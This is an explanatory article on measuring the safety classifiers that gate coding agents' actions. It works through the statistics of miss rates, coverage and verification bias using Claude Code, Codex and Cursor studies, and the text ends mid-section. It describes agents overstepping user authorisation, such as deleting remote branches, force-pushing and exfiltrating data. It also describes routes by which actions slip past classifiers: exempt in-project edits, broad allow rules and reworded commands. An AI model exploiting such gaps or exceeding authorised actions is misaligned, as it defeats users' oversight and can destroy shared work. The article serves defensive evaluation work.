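# Measuring a safety classifier separately from fixed rules, and reporting partial coverage honestly

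## Layered safety systems and the figures used to judge them

A layered safety system is a series of checks between an AI system and the effects of what it does. Each check, or layer, can allow a case, block it, or escalate it, usually to a person. Some layers are fixed rules, written in code or as patterns, that give the same verdict on the same input every time. Others are safety classifiers, AI models that judge whether an input, an output or an action is dangerous. A classifier can handle cases that nobody foresaw well enough to write a rule for, but it also makes mistakes, and its verdict on the same case can change from run to run.

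Many AI products combine a safety classifier with fixed rules. Coding agents are convenient for studying this combination because their makers published a good deal about it in 2026. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, often with the developer's own access rights. The older safeguard was to have a person click "approve" before each risky step, but people tire of doing this. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic about its coding agent, users accept 93% of the approval prompts.

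The same article describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, the version-tracking program that most software teams use. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may well have meant only the branches on their own machine.

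A fixed rule could have stopped this by refusing any command that matches a pattern for deleting remote git branches. But patterns match text, and people can write the same command in more than one way. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that starts with "git -C" and a directory. The other weakness is harder to fix. The command looks identical whether the user said "clean up old branches" or "delete these two branches from the server", so a pattern that blocks it in the first case also blocks it in the second, where the user wants the deletion. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of how guardrails handle authorisation, gives the example of a refund that is legitimate while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone revokes the delegation.

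A classifier receives the user's request along with the proposed command and judges whether the request authorises the command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, printed some of the default instructions that Anthropic gives its classifier, which list "deleting remote branches" among the actions to block. The user can lift that block only by naming the action. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (a push that overwrites history on the server), while "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic also calls these instructions "rules", but they are English sentences that a model interprets, so a catch made under one of them should be credited to the classifier and not to a fixed rule.

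### Three deployed designs

Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 and announced it as the default for most subscribers that August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode takes each action through a fixed sequence of steps, and the first step that matches decides what happens (*Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation). The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first. Next, read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory go ahead without review, apart from a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

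The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material at more length and clears many of the false alarms. In the design Anthropic described at launch, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. Anthropic also withholds tool output, because hostile instructions tend to arrive there.

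User settings change what reaches this classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but keeps narrower ones in force. A user who has allowed every command that begins with "git push" therefore lets many remote branch deletions bypass the classifier, probably without having considered branch deletion.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the default limits block network access, writing outside the workspace, and writing to the folder where git keeps its records. Codex can act within these limits without review but must request approval to cross them. In Auto-review mode, a second agent decides on these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this reviewer as a Codex agent with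 a narrower job, which reads the exact request and a compact transcript that includes tool outputs. Under the default settings, a request to delete a remote or local branch should reach the reviewer, because deleting a remote branch needs network access and deleting a local one changes git's records.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uses the name Auto-review. Its launch note, *Auto-review Run Mode*, lists three checks for shell commands, web fetches and calls to external tools. Calls on the allowlist run immediately, shell commands that can work inside a sandbox run there, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier may read files first, which helps with a command such as "python script.py", where any danger is in the script. It is less clear here whether the classifier would review a branch deletion. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists github.com and gitlab.com among the hosts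 for sandboxed commands, so the network limit alone may not send a deletion on those servers to the classifier.

In all three products, most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic and Cursor state this without giving a figure. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 (7.2%) went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. These figures cover all actions, most of them harmless, so the share of dangerous actions that reaches the reviewer could be much higher or lower than 7.2%.

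None of the vendors presents its classifier as a guarantee. Cursor goes furthest and tells users to treat the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". An engineer can find a hole in a sandbox or a deny rule, close it and check that it stays closed, whereas the best available evidence about a classifier is an error rate.

### Four outcomes and the figures built from them

To compute such a rate, someone first has to label each case as dangerous or harmless. A case is dangerous if the policy requires stopping it, whether or not any layer does. The label depends on both the action and its context, so the same delete command can be dangerous in one session and harmless in the next. Each case then has one of four outcomes: dangerous and stopped, dangerous and allowed, harmless and stopped, or harmless and allowed. The numbers below are invented.

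| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 50 | 9,930 | 9,980 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the system stops, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate, often called the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it stops, 50 of 9,980, or about 0.5%. Precision is the share of stopped cases that were dangerous, 16 of 66, or about 24%.

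So a system that blocks only one harmless action in 200 is still wrong in three out of four of its blocks, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 500 to 1. Precision depends on that ratio. On a test set of 5,000 dangerous and 5,000 harmless cases, the same system, with the same recall and false-block rate, would stop 4,000 dangerous cases and 25 harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore nearly useless for predicting how often a block in daily use will be justified.

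Recall does not change with the ratio of dangerous to safe cases, but it does depend on which dangerous cases are tested. The same classifier could score very differently on twenty crude attempts to wipe a disk than on twenty ambiguous branch deletions.

Recall needs to be reported with the false-block rate, because a system that blocks everything has a recall of 100% but is unusable. *Same Operation, Different Permission* also points out that users frustrated by repeated false denials may switch the guardrail off or grant broader permissions. The two stages of Claude Code's classifier are meant to balance misses against false alarms. The first stage keeps misses low but produces many false alarms, and the second removes most of the false alarms but adds a few more misses.

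Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the figure most people would think of first, and for this purpose it is useless. In the table the system is right 16 + 9,930 = 9,946 times out of 10,000, an accuracy of 99.46%. Now remove the system altogether and allow everything. That is right 9,980 times, an accuracy of 99.8%. Having no protection scores higher. The reason is visible if one writes *p* for the proportion of cases that are dangerous:

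accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-block rate)

When *p* is 0.002, raising recall from 0% to 100% adds only 0.2 percentage points.

The Codex snapshot is an example of the same problem with less artificial numbers. If the seven denied actions were the only dangerous ones among the 10,000, a reviewer that approved every action would have been right 99.93% of the time. The snapshot has no labels, so we don't know how many of the denials were justified, or how many of the 713 approved actions and 9,280 unreviewed ones should have been stopped. Logs of ordinary use are enough to calculate an approval rate, but to calculate recall, someone must also go through the allowed actions and find the dangerous ones.

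### The headline figure

A headline figure is the number that a report puts first and that others repeat. In August 2026 Anthropic led its safety case for auto mode by comparing the classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study, with human testers, who caught 13.6%. A day later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) repeated both figures and added that 11% would still get through.

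The 89% is recall on a set of commands from that study, and other sets give other results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites two miss rates for auto mode, 17% from a test by Anthropic and as much as 81% from outside testers. In its announcement, Anthropic also describes auto mode as routing "each tool call through a classifier", but its documentation exempts file reads, edits in the working directory and whatever the user's allow rules cover. A reader who has only the announcement could easily conclude that auto mode stops 89% of everything dangerous an agent might do, which the study did not measure.

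A developer can fill in the table of four outcomes for the fixed rules alone, for the classifier alone, or for the whole system, including the actions that no layer examines. Each table gives a figure correctly called "recall", but the three figures can differ widely. Which number can a developer publish for such a system, and what can a reader infer from it?

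## The separate test set

Developers write test cases along with a fixed rule. For a rule that blocks force-pushes, these would be several spellings of the command that the rule should catch and some ordinary pushes that it should allow. If the rule gets one wrong, the developer corrects the pattern and reruns the tests until they all pass, so working code normally scores 100% on these cases. That score shows that the rule does what its author intended, but not how it handles commands the author didn't think of.

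Running the classifier on the rule's labelled test cases would show little about how well it does its job, because those cases contain only the text of a command, while the classifier's hard cases depend on the rest of the session. When Anthropic examined the misses of its auto mode classifier, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the force-push or the deletion but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes proposed for review), and the classifier treated that as permission to force-push. A command with no conversation around it cannot produce this error, so a classifier could pass every rule test and still make it regularly.

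Measuring the classifier therefore takes a separate test set, made of cases that need judgement.

### What the set needs

Whoever labels the cases should follow a written policy. Otherwise two sensible people will disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covers the branches on the server, and the classifier's score will partly depend on which of them labeled the case.

The score also depends on how strictly a correct answer is defined. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two classifiers that take a written policy as part of their input. The larger one scored 46.3% on an internal test set and 82.9% and 79.3% on two public ones. These scores aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. The public figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. On the internal set, an answer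 counted as correct only if it matched the labels under several policies at once. For example, a hypothetical classifier that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would match all five only 47% of the time.

The test set should also be labeled under the policy that the classifier is supposed to apply. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models, which are classifiers that screen an AI product's inputs and outputs. The company partnered with NVIDIA, some of whose models it tested, and notes that no common standard exists for such evaluations. It used three public datasets with different labeling criteria. One marks harmful requests, for example, and another marks toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For models that take a policy as input, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one and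 used it on all three datasets. Some of the errors it counted may therefore come from differences between that policy and the one used to label the dataset.

The set needs both dangerous and harmless cases, including harmless ones that look dangerous. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested several prompts that make a general-purpose language model judge whether a text contains a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. One prompt, which cast the model as a security analyst, caught 93% of the injections hidden in outside material but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Without harmless emails in the test, it would have looked like the best prompt. For a coding agent, a suitable harmless case would be deleting a remote branch that the user had named.

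Developers also have to report results on different cases from the ones they tune on. Each time they keep a change to the classifier's prompt because it raised the score, they fit the prompt a little more closely to the tuning cases. The usual remedy is to use one set for development and a separate held-out set that nobody looks at until the design is fixed.

Labels also go out of date when the policy changes. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that whenever Cursor changed the categories of behaviour its coding agent's classifier should recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set. Otherwise, it would have tested the new classifier against the old policy. Claude Code's policy has changed in this way. In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the user's intent could justify an action that matched a block rule. By August, Anthropic had put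 data exfiltration (sending code or secrets somewhere external) into a category the classifier should never approve, even on request. An upload the user explicitly asked for could be labelled harmless under the first policy but dangerous under the second. If the old label stayed in place, the test would count the correct block as a false alarm.

A developer can also avoid relabelling by adjusting the policy to fit old labels. OpenAI did something similar when it reused a moderation dataset from 2022 and adapted one of its policies to account for later changes. The score then measures how well the classifier applies the adapted policy, which may not be how well it applies the policy in force.

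### An evaluation with three test sets

Anthropic published the most complete evaluation of such a classifier in March 2026, with results on three datasets. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls that Claude Code made in sessions run by Anthropic employees, and was used to measure false blocks. (A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a command or fetching a web page.)

The second set held 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third held 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, such as web requests carrying sensitive data, pushes to untrusted servers and credentials embedded in web addresses. Many were disguised. Both sets measured misses.

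| | False-block rate, real calls (10,000) | Miss rate, real overeager actions (52) | Miss rate, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row gives results for the classifier as users get it. If all 10,000 real calls were harmless, the second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40. On the synthetic set, the second stage raised misses from 18 to 57.

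The evaluation is more candid than most because it keeps the three sets apart and draws attention to the worst result, the 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number". But Anthropic does not explain how it labelled the 10,000 calls. If it assumed that all of them were harmless, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include file reads and other calls that never go to the classifier in normal use. If half were such calls, the false-block rate among the rest would be 0.8%.

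The 6.6% in the first row also doesn't match any whole number of misses, since three in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figure could be an average over several runs, but that is a guess.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic also used the 52 cases during development. It tuned the first stage to catch more of them than the second stage does, and used them to decide which parts of the session to show the classifier. This is a sensible use of rare and valuable data, but both miss rates on this set are probably somewhat lower than they would be on new cases.

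### How much 52 cases can establish

17% of 52 is 8.84, so the classifier presumably missed nine actions (9/52 = 17.3%). Had the agents made a different 52 mistakes, the count could easily have been six or thirteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true miss rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

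Here *p* is the observed miss rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the middle of the interval is 19.6% and the margin is 10.2 points, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to about 30%. A classifier that misses one overeager action in eleven is a very different product from one that misses nearly one in three.

The textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is simpler but less reliable here. It rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for small AI test sets. One of its faults is that its lower limit falls below zero whenever the observed rate is less than 1/(1 + *n*/*z*²). For 52 cases that threshold is 6.9%, so the interval for the first stage's miss rate of 6.6% would run from slightly below 0% to 13%, even though a miss rate can't be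 negative.

For planning a test set, though, the simple formula is good enough. Solved for *n*, it gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin *E*:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

If the miss rate is about 17%, a margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.0025, or about 217 cases, roughly four times as many as Anthropic had. A margin of 2 points would require about 1,355. Halving the margin always takes four times as many cases, which is a serious obstacle when each case requires an agent to try something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. Anthropic gives this as the reason the set is so small, and plans to expand it.

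The other two sets are large enough for much narrower intervals. The classifier missed 57 of the 1,000 synthetic attempts, which gives a range of 4.4% to 7.3%. It blocked 40 of the 10,000 real calls, which gives a range of 0.3% to 0.5%. The evaluation therefore measures how often the classifier needlessly blocks a call far more precisely than how often it misses a real danger.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If several of the 52 came from one session, or from the same recurring behavior in one model, the set carries less information than its size suggests and the correct interval is wider.

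### Dangers that nobody noticed

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the cases were selected. The 52 cases are not a random sample of all overeager actions, because an action entered the set only if an employee had denied it or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Medical researchers have long dealt with a close relative of this problem, known as verification bias. It arises when the result of a test influences who gets the definitive examination that establishes whether they have the disease. People with a bad result usually go on to that examination, while most people with a good result go home. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented cancer screening programme for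 500 patients:

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of the 55 cancers, for a recall (called sensitivity in medicine) of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with an abnormal image had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with a normal one. Scaling both groups up to full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal images (50 × 100/75) and 50 among the normal ones (5 × 400/40). Imaging therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This bias normally makes recall too high, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also notes, because too few of the misses are found.

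A team that evaluates its classifier by reviewing only blocked actions introduces an extreme form of verification bias. The team can learn how many blocks were justified, but it will find no misses, so it will measure recall as 100% however bad the classifier is.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the allowed actions as well, but dangerous actions are so rare that, unless the sample is large, the recall estimate depends on one or two cases. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 of 10,000 actions, 30 of those blocked are dangerous, and the team then checks 200 of the 9,900 allowed actions. If the team finds one dangerous action, the estimated number among all the allowed actions is 49.5, and estimated recall is 30/79.5, or 38%. If it finds two, estimated recall is 23%, and if it finds none, 100%.

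Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their screening example, where finding one miss instead of two raised the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 patients that verified only a tenth of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of about 100. A team can do somewhat better by sampling most heavily where misses are likely. In a two-stage design like Claude Code's, one obvious group to sample is the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears.

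Anthropic's 52 cases don't quite fit the textbook pattern because, as far as its description shows, people rather than the classifier chose which actions got a second look. The standard correction assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were verified, so it doesn't apply here. The effect on the 17% depends on whether people and the classifier miss the same things.

People who approve prompts out of habit will let through blatant dangers that a classifier would catch. If many actions went unnoticed for that reason, the true miss rate could be below 17%. Anthropic reports that in the study of human testers behind its 89% figure, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. But those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. Overeager actions are harder to spot because they look like reasonable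 problem-solving, and whatever makes one look reasonable to an employee could easily make it look reasonable to the classifier too. So 17% is more likely to be too low than too high, though no published data settle the question.

### Real and synthetic cases

Developers also generate dangerous test cases because real ones are scarce. Gomes and McPeak took about 12 hours of sessions by Cursor's own developers and removed repeated actions, which left 6,122 labelled rows. These rows showed what ordinary work looks like, but the worst cases occur too rarely in such work. The team therefore generated cases in which the agent might read secrets, touch production data, follow untrusted instructions or do something else with large side effects.

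The team ran all of these cases through the same system that serves Cursor's users, so the test also covered the files that the classifier opens before it decides, and answers that the software cannot parse. The team also ran cases repeatedly to find those where the verdict changed.

This is a sound design, but the article gives no miss rate or false-block rate. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Neither figure is an error rate, because both count justified and unjustified blocks together. To interpret a miss rate or false-block rate, a reader would also need to know how the team weighted the rows. After the team removes repeats, a command that developers run a thousand times a day may count no more than one they run once a month. The classifier could then wrongly block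 a very different share of rows than of daily actions.

A team can produce as many synthetic cases as it wants, including cases of disasters that have not happened yet, and it usually knows the right label because it wrote the case to be dangerous. Writing cases this way also creates their main weakness, because they tend to be clearly dangerous, whereas real dangerous cases come with a plausible reason and permissions that are only partly relevant.

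Anthropic's results fit this account. Its classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic cases and 17% of the real ones, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the synthetic set contains exfiltration and the real set contains overeager behaviour, and exfiltration may be easier to recognise. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write synthetic overeager cases and check whether the classifier misses them about as often as the real ones.

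In the meantime, the two rates should stay separate. If Anthropic had merged the sets, it could have reported about 66 misses in 1,052 dangerous cases, a miss rate of 6.3%. That rate would have been correct, but the 52 cases that most resemble actual use would have barely affected it.

### Public benchmarks and unseen prompts

A developer can download test cases instead of collecting them. Researchers have published many sets of dangerous and harmless prompts, and most guard models come with scores on some of them. The risk is contamination, meaning that the test cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then classify those cases correctly without being able to do the same for new ones.

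In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
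| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The best model on the public prompts lost 57 points of accuracy on the new ones, but accuracy depends on the mix of cases. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against only 7% of the new ones, so a model that allows nearly everything will score lower on the new prompts even if its error rates on harmless and dangerous prompts stay the same. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, allowed 97.3% of the harmless prompts and stopped 21.8% of the dangerous ones over the full test. Those rates give an expected accuracy on the new prompts of 0.07 × 97.3% + 0.93 × 21.8%, or about 27%, close to the 24.8% that Young measured. The change in mix therefore explains nearly all of its drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 83%, but it scored 33.8%, so it was less accurate on the new prompts for reasons beyond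 the mix.

Young says that the study cannot prove that contamination caused it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style, since many wrap a request in business or research language. They also seem to follow a different policy. In one example of an attack, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but a guard model built to stop violence and crime would have good reason to allow that request.

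Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, avoided part of this difficulty by training the classifiers himself, so he knew what data they had learned from. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes as it reads text. He scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random dangerous prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

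With one of the language models, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets that had also supplied training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, than with whole datasets left out.

The likely reason is that classifiers learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, as well as whether it is dangerous. Several of the datasets are entirely dangerous or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well by learning, for example, that anything resembling an office email is safe. Fomin showed that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. He also tried seven standard remedies, but none closed the gap. So keeping individual cases out of training is not enough when the training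 cases come from the same source and share its quirks.

The most dramatic result of this kind is weak evidence of memorisation, because it comes from testing a detector on a task it was not built for. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector of prompt injections, had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark. *GuardNet* presents the difference as evidence of memorisation, but the second benchmark consists of plainly worded harmful requests and harmless counterparts. In tests by Fomin, what appears to be the same detector caught none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the injections hidden in outside material, which is a poor result even for the kind of attack it was built to detect.

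### A test that the developer could not see

The best protection against tuning a classifier to its test set is to have someone else hold the test set. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Claude Code in a two-week pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and the state of the user's files. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

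On this held-out set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic concludes that the hardening generalises beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. That seems fair, but both sets apparently came from Apollo, so the result shows only that the improvement carries over to new attacks from the same source. Fomin's experiments suggest that attacks from a different source could be harder to catch.

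Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates cover the shared and held-out sets combined, so they include the attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. Anthropic doesn't report a separate miss rate for the held-out set or the size of either set, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate to expect in real use, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

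The two held-out figures are still informative because they show what the hardening made worse. If the old miss rate on a set is *m*, the new one is *m*/2 + 0.02 × (1 − *m*). A 12% miss rate falls to 7.8%, but a 4% rate barely improves, to 3.9%. If the old rate were below about 3.8%, the same changes would let more attacks through than before.

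## How much danger reaches the classifier

A miss rate from a separate test set describes only the cases the classifier judges, so it leaves out dangerous actions that never reach the classifier.

Coverage is the share of dangerous cases that reach a layer able to stop them. Layer recall is the share that a layer stops out of the dangerous cases it judges. End-to-end recall is the share that the whole system stops out of all dangerous cases, examined or not. Suppose *N* dangerous cases occur, *n* of them reach the classifier, and it stops *k*. If nothing else in the system can block an action, then

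*k*/*N* = (*n*/*N*) × (*k*/*n*)

or, in words,

end-to-end recall = coverage × layer recall

Coverage caps end-to-end recall because layer recall can't exceed 100%. At 60% coverage, a classifier with 90% layer recall stops 54% of the dangerous cases, and a perfect classifier stops 60%.

The product of coverage and layer recall is exact only when layer recall is measured on the same dangerous cases that reached the classifier. A developer who takes coverage from usage logs and layer recall from a test set assumes that the test cases are about as hard as the ones in the logs.

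The share of all actions that a classifier reviews is a poor guide to coverage. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer checked 720 and denied 7. Suppose all seven denials were justified and the reviewer missed no dangerous actions among the 720. Coverage was then about 88% if one in 10,000 of the 9,280 unreviewed actions was dangerous, but about 43% if one in 1,000 was. Finding out which rate is closer would require labelling thousands of unreviewed actions.

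### An outside test of auto mode

In outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found an end-to-end miss rate of 81%. Their paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, also gives enough counts to separate coverage from layer recall.

The 128 prompts cover four routine chores: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. The 32 prompts for each chore vary in how explicit the request is, how many targets it could match, and whether the environment is low-impact or high-impact. Some prompts order the agent to cancel a named job, while others only remark that a job "could use attention". A written policy always determines which targets the user has authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Alongside the authorised targets are similar ones that the agent must leave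 alone.

Ji and colleagues ran the prompts in isolated containers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and stand-ins for the real command-line tools. One session timed out. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a second AI model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action stayed within the authorised targets.

A human annotator independently labelled 50 of these actions and agreed with the AI judge on 44. According to the study, reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. This small change makes the labels look more certain than they are, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. But none of the six disputes concerned an action on a clearly unauthorised target, the kind the main result depends on.

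The judge labelled 142 actions unsafe, and auto mode stopped 27 of them. The end-to-end miss rate was 115/142, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Actions from the same prompt are not independent, so Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions.

Only 91 of the 142 unsafe actions reached the classifier, a coverage of 64.1%. The other 51 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The classifier caught 27 of the 91 actions it examined, a layer recall of 29.7%, and missed the other 70.3%. Multiplying coverage by layer recall gives an end-to-end recall of 19.0%.

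The published counts allow the same calculation for each chore:

| Chore | Unsafe actions | Examined | Stopped | Coverage | Layer recall | End-to-end recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 35 | 6 | 42% | 17% | 7% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 30 | 15 | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 22 | 5 | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
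| All | 142 | 91 | 27 | 64.1% | 29.7% | 19.0% |

Of the 51 unexamined actions, 49 came from a single chore. In that chore, when the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited project files to get the same result. Without the chore, coverage would have been 97% and end-to-end recall 36%. The 64.1% coverage figure therefore depends heavily on how one simulated environment was built.

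In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier's misses lowered end-to-end recall more than this gap did, although they call the gap their most consequential finding. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would have raised end-to-end recall from 19.0% to 64.1%. Sending every action to the existing classifier would have raised it only to 29.7%, assuming that layer recall stayed the same. The gap still deserves separate attention because improving the classifier cannot close it.

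The exemption also lowers the false-block rate. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it examined, or 31.9%. Another 42 harmless actions were exempt edits, and including them lowers the rate to 19.8%. The full system therefore blocks a smaller share of harmless actions than the classifier does on the actions it examines, but it also misses a larger share of dangerous ones.

#### Is the exemption reasonable?

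Anthropic exempts edits inside the project so that routine coding doesn't wait for the classifier, and argues that people can review those edits through version control. The argument is a good one for source code, because a developer can usually see a bad edit before it goes into use and restore the old version.

Ji and colleagues reply that the argument is weaker when the project directory holds operational state, meaning files that record or control what running systems do. It is also weaker in an automated session, where it may be some time before anyone looks at the edit. If another program has already acted on the changed file, restoring the old version may not undo the damage.

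A team with such files doesn't have to rely on the classifier. Anthropic says in its documentation that deny rules block in every permission mode, so a fixed rule that matches those edits could close part of the gap. The team would first have to identify which files need the rule.

#### Comparing 81% with 17%

Ji and colleagues explicitly reject comparing the 81% with Anthropic's own miss rate of 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from mistakes that agents made in real work, while Ji and colleagues' prompts deliberately test the boundary of what the user authorised, so the two figures can differ without either being wrong.

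The two figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 17% measures the classifier's misses, so the closest figure to compare it with is 70.3%, not 81.0%. Those two figures still come from different workloads, so a fair comparison would require running the same version of the classifier on both sets of cases.

The study also compared auto mode with the same agent running without any permission checks. The agent safely completed 42 tasks (32.8%) in auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without checks. With one run per prompt, chance could easily account for a difference of four tasks.

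These results describe auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since hardened the classifier, so its layer recall on these prompts may well be different now, but the exemption for project edits remains. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. The classifier's coverage therefore matters to more people, though the change doesn't affect its accuracy.

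### What the classifier can observe

All 22 unsafe branch deletions in the test reached the classifier, but it stopped only five. A likely reason is that its input didn't show who owned the branches. The agent gets that information from tool output, which Anthropic withholds from the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent found in a query from one the agent made up.

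The same problem arises when a command runs other code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in both, but in one project it deletes only the build files, while in the other it also deletes the source code and the repository's history. An approver that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

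Anthropic instructs the classifier to check what a harmless-looking command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents, which it can do because its input includes what the agent wrote. But its input may not include a script that was already in the project, so it may be unable to judge it.

#### When two cases look identical

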